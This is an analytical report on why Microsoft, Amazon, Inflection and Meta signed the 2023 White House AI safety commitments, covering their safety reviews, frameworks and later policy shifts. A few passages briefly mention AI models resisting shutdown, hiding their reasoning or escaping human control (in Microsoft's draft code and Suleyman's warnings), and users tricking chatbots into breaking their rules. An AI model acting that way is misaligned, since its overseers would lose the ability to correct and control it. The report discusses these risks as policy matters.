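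### Who would answer for OpenAI's models?

In its paper, Microsoft assigned responsibility for a model mainly to the company that trained it. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft would refer customers to the red-teaming results OpenAI made available and rely on OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. If Microsoft trained a highly capable model itself, it would write a safety plan before training. At least one outside expert would test the model for dangerous capabilities before release, and Microsoft would share a summary of the results with "key stakeholders".

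In July 2023 the strictest of these duties therefore covered models that Microsoft might build one day. They became more relevant in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. Microsoft's more immediate promise, for products such as Bing, was that testers independent of the product team would examine high-risk applications, though they could still be Microsoft employees.

The arrangement was sensible in some ways, because OpenAI knew its models best and had signed the White House commitments itself. But a bank or government department that bought GPT-4 from Microsoft would get OpenAI's findings about the model and Microsoft's findings about the service around it. In the July paper, Microsoft did not promise those customers that it would check the model itself.

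In October, Microsoft (2023) gave a fuller account in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The paper described the company's joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in products. Staff would document the risks and what they had done about them, with outside evaluations where appropriate, for the board to review. Microsoft would then do a separate safety review of each product. According to the paper, the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

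If that account is right, Microsoft had a process for reviewing frontier models about two years before the White House asked for one. The July promises would then have been partly a public commitment to what Microsoft already did, which would make its concern about safety more believable and the promises less demanding.

Later reporting casts doubt on how well the process worked. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely and did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this in the same article,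 saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

Microsoft tested its chatbot in India. Semafor reported that the company did not disclose this at first, and criticised it for failing its own principle of transparency. The dispute is over which model Microsoft used and whether it needed the board's permission.

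Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, but the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey later gave a similar one, based on insiders' accounts, in a book about OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. He had also told them in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Hagey and Kokotajlo may have relied on some of the same people, but Hagey's account has extra weight because it concerns something OpenAI's directors came to hold against Altman. Microsoft probably did run the test without approval, although the published evidence comes from people connected with OpenAI and not from the board's records.

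The episode weakens the October paper as evidence of caution, because Microsoft did not mention the episode when it described the board. It also supports Smith's argument for outside regulation. Two companies that want to release a product can overlook their own review, but they would find it much harder to ignore a licensing authority.

### Customers, misuse or an advantage over rivals?

Microsoft said it wanted to make AI safe and trustworthy. Smith wrote on the day of the signing that the additional promises would lead to more trustworthy systems that benefit "not only our customers, but the whole of society". Outsiders could infer other or more specific motives from the company's position. Microsoft may have wanted to reassure the businesses and governments that bought its partner's technology, worried about misuse, or favoured rules that an established cloud company could meet more easily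 than others.

The aim of reassuring customers explains the promises about contracts, documentation and the yearly report quite well. These went straight to the people who decided whether to buy from Microsoft, who had reason to ask questions after the Sydney episode. Smith told the senators that Microsoft would confirm to customers that it followed the NIST framework. A licence might also have reassured them, by giving OpenAI's models an official approval that Microsoft could not give itself. But know-your-customer rules would have made some of the same customers prove who they were and explain what they were doing. Microsoft could have left those rules out if reassurance had been its only aim.

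Concern about misuse better explains Microsoft's extra promises. If the company had only wanted to look responsible, it could have signed just the common text. Smith argued that the risks of the most capable models were too important, and too little understood, to leave to self-regulation alone. He also proposed rules that would have applied to OpenAI before almost anyone else, because OpenAI had the leading model. A failed review could have delayed products from which Microsoft expected to earn billions.

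Microsoft's conduct with Bing, however, suggests that safety was not always its first concern. A month before the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft had gone ahead quickly, as summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Nadella's testimony in 2026 suggests the same about him. He said that after OpenAI's directors briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, he had suggested mostly general business leaders for its board because "I didn't think the challenge was safety".

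This evidence has limits. Nadella was talking about a management crisis, and Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft cared mainly about money. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Smith's policy staff may also have been sincerely worried while the Bing team hurried to compete with Google. At most, the evidence shows that concern about misuse shaped what Microsoft asked of governments more clearly than it shaped the release of Bing.

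Critics of licensing mainly argue that it hurts competition. The tests, lawyers and security needed for a licence cost roughly the same for any company, so they burden small ones more. Lucy Powell, digital spokesperson for Britain's Labour opposition, favoured licensing but told the conference where Smith spoke that she understood people's fears about "blocking out smaller players" and creating monopolies. IBM, which signed the White House commitments on the day of Smith's testimony, opposed licensing altogether.

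Smith's testimony gives this criticism some support. He noted that leading cloud companies already had ways to identify and block dangerous customers, so they would have had less to build than a small operator. He also wanted the new rules to apply mainly to models and data centres. He thought enforcing existing laws would mostly be enough for applications, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot products, though he accepted labels for AI-generated content and safety brakes for critical infrastructure. Yet he described applications as the layer where AI would most affect people's safety and rights.

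Microsoft's licensing plan would have given it little protection from its largest competitors. Amazon and Google also ran huge, secure data centres and could have obtained the same licences. Small developers would have needed no licence as long as their models stayed below the threshold. Smaller cloud providers and anyone hoping to publish the weights of a frontier model had the most to lose. Microsoft may have welcomed that effect, but it had a business hosting open models, and few small cloud firms threatened it in 2023. An advantage over rivals is therefore more believable as a side benefit of the plan than as Microsoft's reason for proposing it.

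Microsoft also had a simpler reason to seem cooperative. When Smith called for licences in Britain, he was trying to win British approval for Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. He met the finance minister during the same visit and told the conference that if regulators had concerns, "we want to address them". A company that needed governments as customers, and sometimes needed their permission, might volunteer for more than they had asked, though none of this shows that Smith offered support for AI rules in exchange for approval of the deal.

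Microsoft's later position fits that explanation fairly well. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Smith published an essay that warned against heavy-handed regulation and stressed investment, skills and exports. The essay was not a formal reversal, since a narrow licence for a few models is compatible with that warning, but its emphasis was far from that of 2023, when he told senators that a licensing regime was a sensible balance. By 2025 models were more capable and Microsoft faced more competitors, so if it had been motivated mainly by fear of misuse or a wish to keep rivals out, it would have had more reason to press for licences than before. The larger change was in Washington, where the new administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies.

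## Why did Amazon sign as a cloud seller without a leading model?

Amazon sold cloud computing, as Microsoft did, but in July 2023 it had no leading model of its own and no partner as close as OpenAI was to Microsoft. Most of its profit came from renting out computers through its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In the second quarter, AWS had sales of $22.1 billion and an operating profit of $5.4 billion, about 70 per cent of the whole company's operating profit, according to Amazon (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that AWS's growth had slowed for a sixth straight quarter.

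### What Amazon sold

On 13 April 2023 AWS announced Bedrock, a service that lets businesses use models from several developers and adapt them with their own data. The first models came from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon. Amazon added Cohere's models by August and Meta's Llama 2 by October. It also rented out chips for training and running models, including some it designed, and sold finished tools such as CodeWhisperer, which suggests code to programmers.

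Amazon could profit from AI whichever developer had the best model, as long as the developer or its customers used AWS. Several signatories of the White House commitments already used AWS. In its April announcement, AWS named Anthropic, Cohere and Stability AI among the startups that ran on its cloud.

Amazon's own models, called Titan, were a small part of this business. One wrote text, and the other turned text into numbers for uses such as search. Only a few customers could try them in April, and the text models were still in limited preview in October. Most businesses therefore could not use Titan when the White House text listed it beside GPT-4 as an example of the frontier. That makes its quality hard to judge, but Amazon did not emphasize it to investors. When chief executive Andy Jassy summarized the company's recent AI releases for them two weeks after the signing, he named the chips,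 Bedrock and CodeWhisperer, but not Titan. In September, the headline of Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) described Amazon as playing catch-up.

Governments were important customers. In April 2022 the National Security Agency confirmed that it had again chosen AWS over Microsoft for a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion (Washington Technology, *NSA re-awards secret $10 billion contract to Amazon*, 2022). In December the Pentagon picked Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share a $9 billion contract (Copp and O'Brien, 2022), which covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work (Lopez, *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, 2022).

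### The statement of 21 July

On the day of the signing, Amazon published a statement describing the commitments as applying to future models "overall more powerful than any currently released foundation models". (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can adapt.) This wording favours reading the scope clause as fixing the frontier at July 2023, so the commitments would cover more of Amazon's models as the company improved them.

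Amazon also called the commitments "forward-looking" and "aligned with Amazon's approach to responsible and secure AI development". It then described its products. CodeWhisperer could scan code for security flaws and flag suggestions that might fall under an open-source licence. Titan filtered out hate speech and violence, and SageMaker Clarify measured bias in models. Customers could read AI Service Cards, which explained an AWS service's purpose, limitations and best use. AWS had introduced the cards in 2022, before the White House asked for public reports.

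Amazon probably expected the pledge to require little of it, since the more demanding promises would apply only if it built a model stronger than GPT-4. The word "aligned" is weak evidence of this by itself, because a company has reason to claim that it already meets a new standard even when it does not. But Amazon had no model in scope, which makes it easier to believe that the pledge required little.

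Amazon's likely audience was business customers. A bank that uses an AI coding tool has to worry about insecure code and copyright, and those are the problems Amazon chose to discuss. It mentioned biological and cyber dangers only when it listed the White House promises, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic focused on frontier risks. Amazon also sent the head of its cloud division, Adam Selipsky, who appears beside President Biden in a photograph in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023).

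### Did Amazon sign to win customers' trust?

The week after signing, Amazon promoted the pledge to AWS customers in a post titled *Amazon Web Services Reaffirms its Commitment to Responsible Generative AI*. Peter Hallinan, who leads AWS's work on responsible AI, wrote there of building "trust among customers and the broader public." In November, Amazon (2023) announced new features for Bedrock, including safeguards that customers could use in their own applications. Amazon was selling safety features as part of the service, so a public promise about safety supported its sales pitch.

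There are two objections to this motive. Amazon had won its large intelligence and defence contracts before the pledge existed, so public buyers evidently trusted it already. And AWS had reported in April that customers wanted good models, easy integration and protection for their own data. The White House commitments did not directly address these needs, since they are mainly about testing new models and guarding the weights.

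Amazon more plausibly signed to avoid a disadvantage than to gain an advantage. Microsoft and Google, its main competitors in cloud computing, were both signing, so the pledge could not set Amazon apart from them. But if Amazon had refused, a government department choosing between the three might have asked why, and signing was an easy way to avoid that question.

### Did it want a place among the leaders?

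Amazon did not attend the White House meeting in May, but in July it signed the pledges alongside the four companies that had. In its statement, Amazon called itself "one of the world's leading developers and deployers of AI tools and services". By including "deployers", it could claim a leading position based on its cloud services as well as its models.

This recognition had commercial value. Microsoft could offer OpenAI's models on Azure, and a business choosing a cloud for several years would want one that looked likely to have good AI. Amazon's slowing growth gave it another reason to care about appearances. But it did not join the Frontier Model Forum until May 2024, ten months after the Forum began. Amazon may not have qualified sooner, or may not have thought membership worth the trouble. Either way, Amazon probably wanted status as part of its business case for signing, not as a separate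 aim.

### Did it want to influence rules for cloud companies?

Amazon had a large stake in rules for cloud operators, because Microsoft's proposals for licensed data centres and customer checks would have applied to AWS if Congress had adopted them. Yet Amazon proposed no such rules in its July statement.

In October 2023, Amazon gave its fullest account of its own controls in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a paper for the British government's summit. On Bedrock, automated filters could check what users typed and what models produced, block harmful material and look for repeated misuse. AWS could ask customers how they were using the service and suspend those who kept breaking its rules or a model developer's. Its policy for AI services banned, among other things, intentional disinformation, unlawful tracking and weapons that kill without human authorisation. For ordinary rented servers, Amazon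 described a channel for reporting suspicious activity.

Microsoft wanted cloud operators to have legal duties to a regulator, which might include reporting large training runs. Amazon instead described powers it held over its own customers and could use when it judged necessary. These controls were less ambitious than Microsoft's proposal, but they were part of a service Amazon was already selling.

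Amazon also had a commercial reason to avoid reporting duties. It told the British government that Bedrock did not store customers' prompts or the models' outputs. If a government demanded a customer's content, AWS would try to redirect the demand to the customer. A duty to tell officials what customers were training would not break that promise, since the size of a training run is not its content, but it would make AWS seem less discreet. Microsoft was willing to propose the duty even though it had similar customers.

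The White House commitments contain no special duties for cloud operators, which suited Amazon. But Microsoft signed the same text, so the omission does not show that Amazon asked for it. There is little evidence that Amazon signed to shape cloud rules. If it did, it more likely wanted to keep new duties off the agenda than to promote them.

### The investment in Anthropic

On 25 September 2023, two months after the signing, Amazon announced it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. Anthropic would make AWS its primary cloud provider, train its models on Amazon's chips and give Bedrock customers access to future versions of Claude. In the announcement (reprinted in full in AIwire's *Amazon to Invest Up to $4B in Anthropic to Advance Generative AI*, 2023), the companies cited the White House commitments and called them a continuation of work both were already doing.

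The deal gave Amazon a reliable supply of a frontier model without making it the model's developer. Anthropic remained responsible for testing Claude. It explained in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that its governance would not change and that it would test new models before release under its own policy. Amazon would promote and carry out good safety practice on Bedrock. Neither announcement mentions a joint review board like the one Microsoft had with OpenAI.

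This arrangement fits what Amazon had promised in July and suggests why the promise was easy to make. Amazon could sell one of the world's best models while another signatory did the most demanding safety work. Common standards also helped Amazon's business a little, since developers that promised to guard their model weights would need secure computers to store them on.

### From flexible promises to thresholds

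Before the summit, the British government asked several AI companies for their policies in nine areas, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). One question was when a company would consider it unsafe to keep deploying a model. Amazon named no such conditions. It said that it tested whether Titan made harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would, and had found no added risk. It also argued that researchers still lacked shared ways to measure a model's capabilities and that greater capability did not necessarily mean greater risk.

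The answer was reasonable for a company with a modest model in preview. It also left Amazon free to decide later what would count as too dangerous.

Late in 2023 Amazon joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium and offered $5 million in computing credits. The credits were worth about half an hour of AWS sales at that year's rate and presumably cost Amazon less than their face value. Still, they met a need at the institute, and Amazon also asked for better tests of very large models before release. It described the White House commitments as "flexible" in the same announcement, which again suggests it did not find them burdensome.

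David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, looked back on the pledge in a July 2024 post for Amazon, which PYMNTS covered in *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*. He called public fears about AI "understandable yet still largely abstract," praised the cooperation between companies and governments that had followed the pledge, and wanted countries to align their rules. His examples of progress included more than ten AI Service Cards and an invisible watermark in Amazon's image generator. The year before, Amazon had told the British government only that it was exploring watermarks.

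Amazon sells the same cloud services in many countries, so a call for aligned rules is consistent with its interest. The call does not show how strict Amazon wanted the rules to be. In *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, agreed with Zapolsky at the "highest level of generality" but was less satisfied with the details.

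Amazon became much more specific in February 2025, when it published its Frontier Model Safety Framework, in line with a pledge it had made at the 2024 summit in Seoul. Amazon named three dangerous levels of ability:

- A model could guide someone without expertise to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It could help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them.
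- It could replace human researchers entirely in developing models that pose severe risks.

Amazon promised not to release a model that reached any of these levels until it had put adequate safeguards in place. Senior managers would review the tests before deciding on a release, and Amazon would publish information about the tests when it launched the model. This link between test results and release is a real addition to the 2023 promises. But the levels are high, and a model that did most of a researcher's work, for example, would not reach the third.

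The framework applies only to frontier models that Amazon develops. It does not cover Claude, Llama and the other outside models on Bedrock, although AWS earns money from them and has its own filters and rules for their use. The document discusses weapons, but Amazon also wrote it for potential cloud customers. It has a long section on security practices, in which Amazon calls AWS the most secure global cloud to build on.

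### Did Amazon's incentives change when it built stronger models?

Amazon replaced Titan with Nova as its main model family, and in 2025 it released Nova Premier, the most capable of the early Nova models. Amazon reported that Nova Premier scored 87.4 on the MMLU knowledge exam, one point above GPT-4's score in 2023. On this one measure, it was ahead of the July 2023 frontier but behind the frontier of its own time, since GPT-4.5 scored 91.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.1. Whether the White House commitments covered Nova Premier could therefore depend on how one reads the scope clause. They probably did cover it under the reading that Amazon's 2023 statement favours.

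Amazon evaluated Nova Premier for all three dangers in its framework rather than using that ambiguity to avoid testing. In its answers to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a reporting scheme that grew out of G7 work, it described Nova as offering "frontier intelligence" and explained how it applied the same thresholds. Becoming a more serious developer thus brought Amazon duties that had been hypothetical in 2023. This cause is hard to separate from outside pressure, because many developers published similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an analysis by a research group that tests AI models, counted twelve.

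In July 2026 Amazon began winding down most of its Nova models to concentrate on a single frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 December it released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work (Amazon, 2026). Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a programming test, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Amazon's own software engineering test it scored 65.4, well below Opus 5.5 at 85.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 80.8.

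Ergo changes Amazon's interests more than Nova did. Amazon published Ergo's weights, saying that customers had asked for control over their AI. It now has a reason to oppose rules against publishing weights, which it lacked when it signed the pledges as the maker of Titan. Some of its safeguards are also harder to apply. Its framework relies partly on filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and a customer who runs Ergo on private hardware can leave them out.

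The cloud business is still at least as important to Amazon as it was in 2023. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes AWS as a $184 billion company, which presumably refers to annual sales and is about twice its rate in mid-2023. The day after releasing Ergo, Amazon announced that regulated businesses could run Claude on AWS equipment in their own data centres (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations*, 2026). *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) describes Amazon as still determined to earn more from AI than it could by supplying infrastructure. Amazon now competes with Anthropic for some customers, but it still profits when those customers choose Claude.

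## What did Inflection gain as the smallest signatory?

Inflection was the youngest and smallest of the seven companies that signed in the first round, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald. It had one product, a free chatbot called Pi, and depended on its own model, while Amazon could profit from AI whichever company built the best one.

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in early 2022. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later worked on AI products and policy at its owner, Google. Simonyan had been a DeepMind researcher. Hoffman, a venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn, was an early backer of OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board. These connections may help explain how such a young company came to join the negotiations, though that is a guess. In May 2023 Inflection had about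 30 employees, according to the Forbes article *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi*.

### A modest chatbot and a very large computer

Inflection deliberately made its chatbot, Pi, do less than competing chatbots. Pi did not write code, school essays or marketing plans, and Suleyman said in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* (Kahn, 2023) that this made it "hopefully a little bit more safe". Inflection trained it to give short, sympathetic answers, partly to reduce the chance of it saying something disturbing. Pi could remember at least 100 turns of conversation, and Suleyman hoped it would help people with loneliness and stress. He planned to charge a subscription eventually, so that the company would not have to sell its users' data or attention. That business needed people to trust it with private matters, and Suleyman was already promoting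 Pi as safer than other chatbots two months before the White House ceremony.

On 29 June 2023, about three weeks before it signed the pledges, Inflection AI announced that it had raised $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, bringing its total funding to $1.525 billion. The round was a mix of cash and cloud credit and valued the company at $4 billion, according to Hu and Varghese's Reuters report, *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents*.

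Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it estimated would rank second among the world's listed supercomputers. Suleyman said the cluster would let the company train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4 (Shin and Kahn, 2023, *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn*). Its model at the time was still behind GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, although the company said it beat GPT-3.5 and Meta's first LLaMA on a range of tasks.

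### The statement of 21 July

Amazon had responded to the pledge mainly by describing its products. Inflection AI, whose only product was a friendly chatbot, responded with a strong form of the frontier-risk framing. *The precautionary principle* (2023), which the company published on the day of the signing, warned that within a decade an AI might quickly become better than people "at every conceivable cognitive task". It said the great challenge was to contain such systems so that they always stayed under meaningful human control.

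Inflection was also unusually frank about the pledge, calling it "a small but positive first step". It complained that safety work had been stuck in meetings, academic journals and Twitter threads, and hoped the voluntary measures would eventually lead to comprehensive regulation.

The statement was less demanding about Inflection's own duties. It highlighted three of the promises, on red-teaming, openness and sharing information. For the first two, it mostly described what the company already did, such as testing its models continuously and keeping a public list of Pi's known limitations. Amazon also presented much of the pledge as existing practice.

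As the 2024 presidential election approached, Inflection asked for a law banning the use of AI and chatbots in electioneering, which went beyond the White House commitments. The ban would probably have had little effect on Inflection's business, because Pi was a companion and did not write campaign material, whereas general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT could. The proposal may still have been sincere, but it is weak evidence that Inflection would accept limits on its own business.

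Suleyman told the Associated Press after the ceremony that the industry was "supercompetitive" and that "we wouldn't come together under other circumstances". He said that letting red-teamers try to break the models, and then sharing their methods with other developers, was a significant commitment. The pledges promise less sharing than that, but his remark about competition suggests that the White House could bring together companies that a startup could not. On its own, Inflection could hardly have persuaded Google and OpenAI to exchange safety information with it.

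### The October safety policy

Suleyman spent the following months arguing for international oversight. In Foreign Affairs and the Financial Times, he called for a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to establish what scientists agree on about AI's present and future abilities. On 30 October 2023, Inflection AI endorsed a G7 code of conduct and President Biden's executive order on AI in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

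In 2023, Inflection AI published *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The company wanted developers to replace "launch and iterate" with "iterate and launch", meaning they should test a model many times before the public could use it. Inflection could not release a model that failed its internal standards. The safety team did not answer to the product team and could delay a launch or scrap a feature.

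Inflection's rule against releasing models that failed its standards went further than the White House text, but it was hard to check because Inflection set the standards itself. The examples it gave of what they covered were harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content. It did not specify a level of dangerous ability at which it would stop making its models larger. It had begun to investigate whether its models posed a biosecurity risk, and said it was testing more widely for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

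Part of the policy described work Inflection had done since July. The company had started a bug bounty for invited researchers only and planned to open it more widely by the end of the year. Its safety team monitored for suspicious behaviour around the clock, with automatic alerts for systematic attempts to defeat the safeguards. Inflection had not yet published the technical safety paper that it had said in July was forthcoming.

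### Concern, status and access

There are good reasons to think the concern was sincere. The founders had set Inflection up as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose as well as profit. Before the White House published any commitments, they had already limited what Pi could do. Suleyman also warned that machines might come to surpass people at everything, though praising the pledge would have been enough if the company had wanted only a reputation for safety.

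Yet Inflection was planning models ten times the size of GPT-4. Someone who fears such systems can still decide to build them, reasoning that careful developers should be at the frontier and help write the rules. Suleyman had said something similar on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he valued being "at the table". The argument is coherent but also convenient, because it lets a company treat its own growth as a contribution to safety.

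Inflection's gain in status is easier to see. An Associated Press photograph from that day shows Suleyman listening to President Biden beside the head of Amazon's cloud business and the presidents of OpenAI and Meta. Inflection's statement said it was partnering with "other major AI labs", though the scope clause listed none of its models among the leading ones. This recognition could help a small company hire researchers and reassure users. Investors had already put in $1.3 billion by then, so the recognition could have persuaded them only if they knew in June that the invitation was coming.

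Inflection attended the British summit and told the government there that it wanted to work with policymakers on official channels for reporting about models. This access to officials is weaker evidence of why Inflection signed, because a founder worried about AI would want such meetings, and so would one who expected regulation and hoped to influence it. Signing didn't require Suleyman to give up much, and Inflection probably did so both because he believed in the cause and because the pledge gave his company a status that its products had not yet earned.

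### Were the duties lighter for a small company?

At first the pledges asked very little of Inflection, because it had no model strong enough for their scope clause to cover. OpenAI could expect its next flagship model to be covered, while Inflection would first have to catch up.

The company's duties would have become heavier if it had carried out its plan. The Associated Press reported that some upstart competitors feared the cost of regulation would push out small firms, but Inflection, an upstart itself, asked for comprehensive regulation anyway. That is only moderate evidence of its sincerity, because a company with $1.5 billion could have paid for a compliance team more easily than most startups could. Inflection had less staff time to spare than money, since testers and security engineers would have made up a larger share of its small staff than of a bigger signatory's.

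Sharing information probably favoured Inflection. Suleyman had told Kahn that, before launching Pi, the company benefited from seeing how people tricked ChatGPT, Bing and Bard into breaking their rules. Rivals with far more users would discover more such attacks, so Inflection stood to receive more information than it gave.

The heavier duties may never have applied to Inflection, because matching the frontier was not enough to bring a model into scope. Inflection-2.5, the company's last model before its founders left, had general abilities broadly comparable to those of many competitors, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

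### Microsoft hires the team

On 19 March 2024, eight months after the signing, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman and Simonyan. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them. Suleyman became chief executive of a new consumer division, Microsoft AI, and Simonyan its chief scientist.

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million without buying the company, of which $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring of its staff, according to press reports summarised in Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. Reuters' source said Inflection used the licence fee to pay investors, some of whom received one and a half times their investment.

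Competition authorities asked whether this was in effect a takeover. Microsoft argued that individual employees had chosen to resign and accept its offers, and that hiring people is a normal part of a free labour market. The CMA disagreed and treated the deal as a merger. It reasoned that models go out of date quickly, so the team that develops them is the core of such a business, and Microsoft had acquired nearly the whole team along with the right to use its earlier work.

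The CMA still cleared the deal in September 2024 because it found that Pi put little pressure on competitors. Pi had a very small share of British visits to chatbots and had failed to increase or sustain its user numbers. Rivals could easily copy its sympathetic manner if customers came to value it. Inflection had said publicly in March 2024 that Pi had more than a million daily users, but that was evidently too few to make it a strong competitor. The finding suggests that Inflection's place at the White House in 2023 owed more to its founders, funding and plans than to its market position.

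The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, according to a Reuters report on XM, but made no decision. Seven member states had asked it to investigate, then withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court restricted such referrals. Germany's Bundeskartellamt called the deal a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), but said it could not review the deal because Pi had too few German users. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation and subpoenaed both companies, according to Engadget's *FTC launches an antitrust probe into Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI*. Microsoft told GeekWire it was confident it had met its legal duty to report transactions.

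### A promise without the people who made it

Inflection survived as a company and remained a signatory. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to selling AI to businesses and offered them Inflection-2.5, including through Microsoft's Azure cloud. In August 2024 it said it would limit how many messages free users could send Pi, to reduce the load on its chips, and let users export their conversations. Wang and colleagues still graded Inflection separately when they checked the signatories' conduct in 2025.

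The CMA's reasoning about expertise also applies to safety. Red-teaming and round-the-clock monitoring depend on people who know the models, but a signatory can lose those people without breaking the White House commitments. The commitments do not require new managers to rebuild a safety team or tell the government that the team has gone. Inflection was also much less likely to build a frontier model after the deal, because Microsoft gained access to its computing clusters as well as its researchers. The most demanding promises therefore lost most of their practical importance for Inflection.

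The departing employees did join another signatory, Microsoft, which had promised more than Inflection had. But this was luck, because the promises were made by companies and would not have covered the employees' work at a firm that had not signed.

### Suleyman's arguments at Microsoft

Suleyman could not immediately build the giant models he had planned at Inflection when he moved to Microsoft. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train, according to Fortune (2025). After the two companies renegotiated, he announced a new team in November 2025 to pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning extremely capable AI that serves people and stays under their control.

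His argument had changed little since 2023. He told Albergotti, in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025), that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". A month later he promised, in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create 'Human Aligned' Super Intelligence* (2025), that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us". By then he was a senior executive at one of the world's largest companies and had no startup to promote. This makes it more likely that he meant his warnings in 2023, though a reputation for caution is useful to Microsoft too.

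In September 2026 his division published a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the draft was 37 pages long and would guide development from 2027. It forbids the models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). These rules are far more specific than anything Inflection signed at the White House, but Microsoft wrote them for itself and can change them.

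Suleyman also returned to the idea that competitors should cooperate. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that it was time for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, and that this would mean disclosing their models' capabilities to third parties. The 2023 text had let each company choose its own testers and decide which dangerous findings to publish. *Really, really nervous* (Abhijith M B, 2026) reported that in November 2026 he called AI that improves AI a dangerous capability, while Microsoft continued to compete at the frontier and add AI agents to Windows.

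## Why did Meta sign while giving its model weights away?

Inflection, OpenAI and Anthropic kept the weights of their best models secret. Meta signed the same commitments three days after it had put the weights of Llama 2, its best model, online for almost anyone to download. Meta could sign because the commitments restrict what a company does with weights only before it releases them, though this doesn't explain why it wanted to.

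### From a leak to Llama 2

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, its first large language model to attract wide attention. Only approved researchers could download the weights. Within days someone put the full model on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and Meta lost control of who used it.

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate technology subcommittee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA (US Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta "should have known" the model would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. As an example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, while LLaMA complied. The senators also found Meta's documentation thin compared with OpenAI's. They doubted that research was Meta's only reason for sharing the model, since its chief AI scientist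 had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

Blumenthal and Hawley accepted that outside researchers could find flaws in open models, and that such models might stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they thought that, for now, a company could respond to abuse more effectively if it kept control of its model. They asked Zuckerberg whether Meta had guidelines for when to withhold a model from the public, for instance because it was very capable at particular tasks. They also reminded him that Meta was under a consent decree, a binding settlement with the Federal Trade Commission.

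The letter came at a bad time for Meta, three weeks after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI in general. Zuckerberg declined to comment on it, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to what the company called an "open science-based approach".

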